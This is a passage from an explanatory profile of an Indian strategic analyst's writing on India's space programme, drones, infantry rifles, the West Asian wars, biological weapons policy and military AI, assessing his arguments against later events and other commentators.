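### Newspaper articles

Ramanathan had written about some of these ideas in newspapers in 2023, after ISRO's uncrewed Chandrayaan-3 landed near the Moon's south pole on 23 August. In *Why India must now prepare for lunar geopolitics as well*, published in the Times of India, he pointed out that this was the first controlled landing in the region.

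His Hindustan Times article *Chandrayaan will help us profit from the heavens* discussed the economics of space. He wrote that space, unlike information technology and biotechnology, was still a state-led industry, and that governments could act as anchor customers until parts of it became self-sustaining. He defended exploration on the ground that practical satellites need innovation that only exploration can drive. "Only" seems too strong, since his own lunar paper credits private companies with greatly reducing the cost of satellites and launches, and he notes in the article that most funding, both private and public, goes to practical uses.

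In February 2024 Modi presented the four air force test pilots chosen for Gaganyaan. The next day Ramanathan wrote in the Times of India that the project could make India the fourth country able to send people into space by itself (*In final frontier, 4 is the first number*). He wrote about private space stations again that September, after SpaceX carried out the first commercial spacewalk. In *That giant step for Isro*, he argued that India would have to overcome diplomatic and institutional hurdles to take part in a future with such stations.

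### The Indian programmes since

In 2023 Ramanathan thought a crewed Gaganyaan flight was unlikely before 2025. By mid-2025 the government had scheduled it for early 2027, according to its Press Information Bureau. The bureau's *India's Space Odyssey* (2026) still described both Gaganyaan and India's planned space station as in preparation. The Week's *Shubhanshu Shukla's space odyssey sets stage for India's space ambitions* (2025) reported that India planned to launch the station's first module in 2028 and finish the station by 2035.

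One of the four pilots, Shubhanshu Shukla, reached space sooner by flying to the International Space Station in June 2025 as pilot of a foreign company's mission on a SpaceX capsule, according to ISRO's *Successful Launch of Axiom Mission 4*. The flight was close to Ramanathan's advice to gain experience through commercial partners. He had also written in 2023 that the goals of the planned visit were unclear, and they remained so. India's Department of Space gave no formal rationale for buying the seat, which cost about $70 million, according to Indian Space Progress' *Was Shukla's Axiom-4 flight to the International Space Station worth it*. Some Indian space enthusiasts called the flight a joyride and others a national achievement.

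ISRO has also kept up its partnership with Voyager, which plans a private station called Starlab. An opinion article in South First, *Subhanshu Shukla's space trip before ISS splash*, accepts that ISRO will have to use private stations for a while but expects their owners to charge more than a visit to the International Space Station would cost. It therefore argues that India should build its own station faster. This is a reasonable objection to relying on commercial stations, but owning one is expensive too. By the figures in Ramanathan's paper, NASA alone spent about $3 billion a year on the International Space Station, nearly twice ISRO's whole budget, although India's station would be much smaller.

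Indian policy on the Moon seems to lean away from Ramanathan's advice. Scholz (2026), in *India's Space Policy*, describes the government's aim as strategic autonomy in civilian space. Abishek (2026), in *India's Moon race*, sets out a route in which India learns to send people into space through Gaganyaan, then learns to keep them there on the station, and could later build a lunar base. This route is much like the Chinese one that Ramanathan thought India could not afford to copy.

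The Artemis II flight around the Moon in 2026 supports his argument. Ramanathan discussed the flight on Takshashila's podcast, All Things Policy, in the episode *Artemis II and Return To The Moon*. The crew included a Canadian, so Canada, which has no rocket able to carry people, sent an astronaut around the Moon before India had put one in orbit on its own. However, Canada had worked with NASA for decades, and India might have to wait a long time for a seat.

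Private industry has grown much as he hoped. The Press Information Bureau counted more than 400 Indian space startups in February 2026, up from one in 2014. The private rocket Vikram-1 has since reached orbit, and India could become a hub for private launches, according to The Space Review. So far the business is mostly launching small satellites, which is little evidence of whether commercial partners can make human spaceflight affordable.

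There is still no new binding treaty on the Moon. Another article in The Space Review warns that early practice could shape lunar activity for decades, and notes that the United States has historically preferred to set rules through practice. Ramanathan had the same worry in 2024, but the American preference makes Washington less likely to accept the treaty he wanted India to ask for.

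## Drones, current wars and military AI

Ramanathan has written much less about conventional weapons than about nuclear weapons and space. His main contributions are two short 2024 articles, one on drones and one on infantry rifles, in Moneycontrol, an Indian business news site. He has also co-written two papers on the wars in West Asia and one on biological weapons. His colleagues have written Takshashila's papers on military AI.

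### Drones

The drone article, from mid-2024, opens with Ivan Bloch, a Polish-Russian banker who published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. Bloch predicted that machine guns and long-range artillery would produce a stalemate. Armies on the Western Front began to find a way out only after two years of slaughter, and by the end of the First World War the victors had learned to combine tanks, artillery and heavily armed infantry. Ramanathan thinks drones now deserve the attention that analysts of that war gave to tanks and submarines (Takshashila Institution, *Drone Warfare, And Why India Must Move Fast*, 2024).

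He draws three lessons for India. Small, cheap drones are transforming land warfare from the "air littoral", usually defined as the airspace below 10,000 feet. Drones that can stay up for a long time are changing air power more slowly, but in the right circumstances they can hit bases, suppress air defences and send back intelligence from deep inside enemy territory. Warships will also become more vulnerable. Ukraine's successes at sea had all been near the coast, but Ramanathan thought that aerial, surface and underwater drones might soon swarm fleets in the deep ocean. This is his most speculative claim, because drones would need a long range to reach a fleet there, and that makes them more expensive.

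In the Moneycontrol article *Drones are changing warfare. India needs to move fast*, Ramanathan recommends that India prefer joint ventures to self-reliance and that its armed forces and industry learn to work together.

Many Indian writers on defence would reject the preference for joint ventures. Sinha (2025), in *Akash System, AI Drones, And Why India Can't 'Outsource' Security*, argues that a country that cannot make its own arms is at the mercy of the countries that sell them. Klair (2026), in *Innovation Management in Autonomous Drone Systems*, calls domestic development of autonomous drones a strategic imperative. India's experience partly supports them. It has long assembled foreign weapons under technology-transfer agreements, and The India Center's *From Assembly to Innovation* describes how one-sided these were. Sellers explained how to assemble the equipment but often not why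 the design worked. They usually withheld critical components, and they restricted production, upgrades and exports.

A joint venture should work better than a licence, because the foreign company owns part of the business and loses money if it fails. But the foreign company may still make important parts abroad, and its government can stop it from sending them. Ramanathan had considered this risk in the Takshashila Institution's *The Techno-Economic Impact of the Israel-Hamas War* (2023), which he wrote with Satya Sahu, Sarthak Pradhan and Pranay Kotasthane. Israel has sold India many drones, and a joint venture called Adani Elbit was due to make the Israeli Hermes 900 in India. Ramanathan and his co-authors warned that in a regional war Israel would supply its own forces first, and that India might have to suspend defence ties for years.

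Ramanathan does not seem to have answered the objection directly. He comes closest in the same paper, where he and his co-authors argue that a politically isolated Israel would want to prove itself a reliable supplier. India could then bargain for better terms, or buy through the American subsidiaries of Israeli companies. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about Israel's isolation, but it does not address the possibility that Israel could run short of drones.

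One problem with self-reliance is producing enough weapons. According to an opinion article in ThePrint, the wars in Ukraine and Iran have used up hundreds of missiles and drones a day, and India's limited manufacturing base probably could not keep up. The article suggests that India might do better to convert civilian factories in wartime. So a good test of any joint venture is how many drones India could still build if the partner stopped sending parts.

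### The fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan both used drones when they fought in May 2025. According to Gateway House, an Indian think tank, India attacked in waves. Decoys and drones with electronic warfare equipment went in first, to overwhelm Pakistani radar and draw a response from missile batteries. Armed drones and one-way "kamikaze" drones followed, guided by other drones. Quadcopters and other small aircraft did reconnaissance.

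This fits Ramanathan's claim that drones can help suppress air defences. It is weaker evidence for his claims about land warfare, because neither army mounted a large ground offensive that small drones might have stopped. Deependra Singh Hooda, a retired lieutenant general, told DW that Ukraine was the clear example of how drones change the battlefield, and that the May fighting gave an idea of what this could look like in South Asia.

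Some Indian observers were more concerned with defence against drones. Sathe (2025), a retired air commodore, wrote in *Drones Are What India Needs For Future Wars* that the main lesson was India's need for better protection against multiple drone attacks. Gateway House also expects India to face more drones on a narrower front, which would be harder to stop. Ramanathan's three lessons cover what drones can attack but not how to shoot them down.

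India has since put more effort into training. Its Border Security Force opened its first drone warfare school in June 2025, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), which also warns that drones on a tense border could stray into foreign airspace or lead one side to blame the other by mistake. The air force had used its medium-altitude drones only for surveillance and reconnaissance, but it may move towards long-range strikes once India receives the American MQ-9B. Indian industry can supply some weapons without a foreign partner. Solar Industries, a Nagpur company, has developed the Nagastra-1 and delivered it to the army. It is India's first home-grown loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it.

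Takshashila has a research paper on drones as well, *Traffic in the Air*, but the Takshashila Institution credits it to Anushka Saxena alone.

### Rifles

In August 2024 the American company SIG Sauer announced that India had ordered another 73,000 of its SIG716 rifles. Grevatt, in *India orders additional SIG716 rifles*, notes that the army had bought 72,400 in February 2019. Ramanathan, in *Indian Army needs to abandon its ad hoc approach*, argued that the army should use the time these rifles gave it to sort out a "small arms mess" that piecemeal buying had created, and should base future purchases on data.

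The army had long been looking for a new rifle. It decided in 2007 to move away from the INSAS, an Indian design, according to ThePrint. Sources in the defence establishment partly blamed the delay on Indian manufacturers, saying that some passed off foreign designs as their own, could not produce enough weapons, or repeatedly asked for extensions before trials.

The Tribune's *The raw truth about the procurement of small arms* defends the army's eventual choice of two rifles. The SIG716 suits specialised combat roles because it is more accurate and has more stopping power, while the AK-203 is reliable and easy enough to use for general issue. This division may be sensible, but that doesn't show the army planned it from the start. Two orders for the same rifle, five years apart and almost equal in size, look more like the piecemeal buying that Ramanathan described.

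Better data could help settle whether the SIG716's advantages justify supplying a second kind of ammunition. It would help less with manufacturers that can't deliver, although that problem may be shrinking. Business Standard's *A big moment for small arms* (2026) describes an Indian industry that has progressed from amateur designs to exports.

### The wars in West Asia

The 2023 working paper is mainly about how the Israel-Hamas war could affect India's economy and its access to technology. Sahu and colleagues begin with India's stake in the region. The Gulf states and Iraq supplied 57% of India's crude oil imports and 74% of its natural gas imports in the 2022–23 financial year. About 8.8 million Indians lived in six Gulf states, and five of those states provided 29% of India's remittances in 2020–21. Israel matters much less to India's economy overall, but it sold India $2.9 billion of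 arms between 2012 and 2022, mostly sensors, missiles, guided bombs and drones.

They then consider four ways the war might go in 2024:

- Israel becomes isolated from everyone but the United States. India might pause negotiations on large arms deals, and Indian companies might avoid Israeli partners, but existing contracts would probably survive.
- The war drags on and Israel becomes unstable. Some arms would arrive late and chips could run short, but the harm to defence ties would be minor and brief.
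- The war spreads across the region. This is the worst outcome, because it would raise the price of oil, endanger Indians in the Gulf and make Israeli arms both harder to get and politically costly to buy.
- Israel wins quickly. India would suffer almost no harm.

According to the paper, India had built its approach to the region on the assumption that Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would stay broadly aligned, and had accepted weaker ties with Iran as a consequence. If the war broke that alignment, India would have to put its Arab partners first and return to the more distant, transactional policy of the 1990s and 2000s. Sahu and colleagues recommend that the National Security Council track the war and prepare contingency plans, and that India develop its strategic oil reserves further, as Ramanathan had recommended during the oil price war of 2020.

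On 4 October 2024, three days after Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel, Madhavan and Ramanathan updated the argument in the Takshashila Institution's *Implications for India from West Asia's War*. They identify three sources of strain on Indian policy. Friendship with Israel was causing India more diplomatic difficulty. Continued civilian deaths could divide Israel from the two Gulf monarchies. India also had to keep its relations with Iran from getting worse, having agreed that year to operate Iran's Chabahar port for a decade.

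They thought fighting in the Persian Gulf would be devastating but was unlikely, since Iran had so far been "more calibrated than reckless". They advised India to stay cautious but flexible, keep some distance from Israel's actions, and be ready to move quickly if alignments changed. This advice is sound but rather general, and they don't say how large a change should prompt India to act. The brief also carelessly describes oil as jumping from $1.09 to $70.92 a barrel, when the price had presumably risen by $1.09.

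### Biological weapons

In *The New Bioweapons Peril*, Naik and Ramanathan (2022) argue that gene editing has made modifying pathogens cheaper and quicker, and could turn biological weapons from unreliable weapons into ones that states can aim. They add that small drones could help attackers spread the pathogens. They stress that there is no evidence that the virus behind Covid-19 was a weapon.

They think a state would consider whether its victim could identify it, whether the weapon would work, and what would happen if the state were caught. For the first question, they use a study of terrorism by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, which found that investigators identified the perpetrators in 42% of 18,328 attacks. Among attacks that killed ten or more people in NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Israel, investigators identified the perpetrators in 36 out of 37. A biological attack could be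 harder to trace because symptoms take time to appear and a modified pathogen may closely resemble a natural one.

Biological weapons are also poor battlefield weapons, because nobody can time an epidemic to suit a military operation. They are better suited to disrupting an economy, but the attacker faces a trade-off. A mild disease is harder to trace and may spread widely, possibly to the attacker's own people, while a deadly disease with obvious symptoms is easier to contain.

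Naik and Ramanathan imagine five uses: assassination, mass murder by terrorists, attacks on besieged cities in civil wars, "less-lethal" attacks between states, and a last act of revenge by a collapsing regime. In a less-lethal attack, one state might sicken another's troops for a few weeks, or infect its livestock, without killing anyone. They point out that a nuclear threat isn't credible against such a limited attack. The biological exception to India's no-first-use pledge therefore offers little protection against the kind of attack a cautious state would be most likely to try.

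The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its support unit had three people, compared with about 500 at the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty. Negotiators spent years on a verification scheme, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would steal secrets from its biotechnology companies. To get around this, Naik and Ramanathan propose a permanent scientific board that would rate the risk of using a particular technique on a particular organism. Editing the genes of a flu virus, for example, would rank far above keeping ordinary *E. coli*. The board would also set minimum standards for laboratories and keep a database of outbreaks. Countries would agree on a time limit for detecting an unusual outbreak, perhaps 72 hours, and on penalties for attackers.

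The penalties are the weak part of the plan. Naik and Ramanathan concede that without mandatory verification, sanctions may work only against obvious weapons such as toxins and genetically manipulated organisms. That would leave out the ambiguous attacks that worry them most. The database and faster detection would still be useful because they would also help against natural epidemics.

### Military AI

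Takshashila's papers on AI in warfare are mostly by Madhavan. Madhavan and Sahu (2024) thank Ramanathan for "valuable contributions and feedback" on their primer, *A Survey of Military AI Technologies*.

Madhavan and Sahu classify military AI by what it does and by how much control people keep. A person may make every final decision, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or have no part once it is running. They reject the common comparison between AI and nuclear weapons and argue that steam power is a better analogy, because AI is a set of technologies that spreads into other products. They also think that old military systems and procedures, along with the limits of the technology, hold back the use of AI.

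Madhavan is the sole author of *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS* (2025), a paper on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select targets and apply lethal force without human intervention. She finds that governments agree on the importance of "meaningful human control" but not on what it means, or on whether they need a binding treaty. AI also has so many civilian uses that inspectors would struggle to monitor it. She is particularly worried about weapons that loiter for long periods, because they have more time to misidentify a target.

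A third paper, the Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (November 2025), has no names under its "Authors" heading, so it is unclear who wrote it. It raises the same concern about loitering as Madhavan, and its plan to establish norms before a treaty resembles Ramanathan's case for a no-first-use pledge, but neither similarity is good evidence of authorship.

India has so far called a binding treaty premature. The unnamed authors think a total ban is unlikely, and want India to promote these rules instead:

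- Human control should be mandatory, and a weapon should not escape regulation merely because a person supervises it.
- Autonomous weapons should operate only for limited periods and within limited areas. Those that can loiter for a long time should have no autonomy in engaging targets.
- No state should use LAWS in its nuclear forces.
- India should advocate a binding treaty once states have widely adopted these principles.

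The time and area limits are the most practical of these, because a commander could write them into orders without waiting for governments to agree on a definition. The proposal is less clear about what it would forbid. It places fully autonomous lethal weapons in its "unacceptable risk" category, yet most of its rules cover how to use LAWS responsibly. It also rates semi-autonomous nuclear weapons as only "high risk", one level below unacceptable.

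The Takshashila Institution's newspaper articles on military AI are not credited to Ramanathan either. Its *Commentary* page credits one on AI and intelligence sharing to Yusuf Unjhawala. In another, summarised in its *AI and the Military*, Madhavan argues that the Indian armed forces lack the digitised data and money to adopt AI widely. ThePrint's *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch nuclear weapons* combines AI with Ramanathan's main subject, but Takshashila's listing names no author, so there is no basis for crediting him.

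Ramanathan has written little about AI in his signed work beyond the passing mention in his 2019 paper on nuclear first use. He is not known to have discussed the subject on a podcast or in a newsletter. The closest is a 2023 episode of All Things Policy, listed by Kotasthane in *Technopolitik*, in which he and three colleagues discussed technology agreements between India and the United States, including those on semiconductors and telecommunications.
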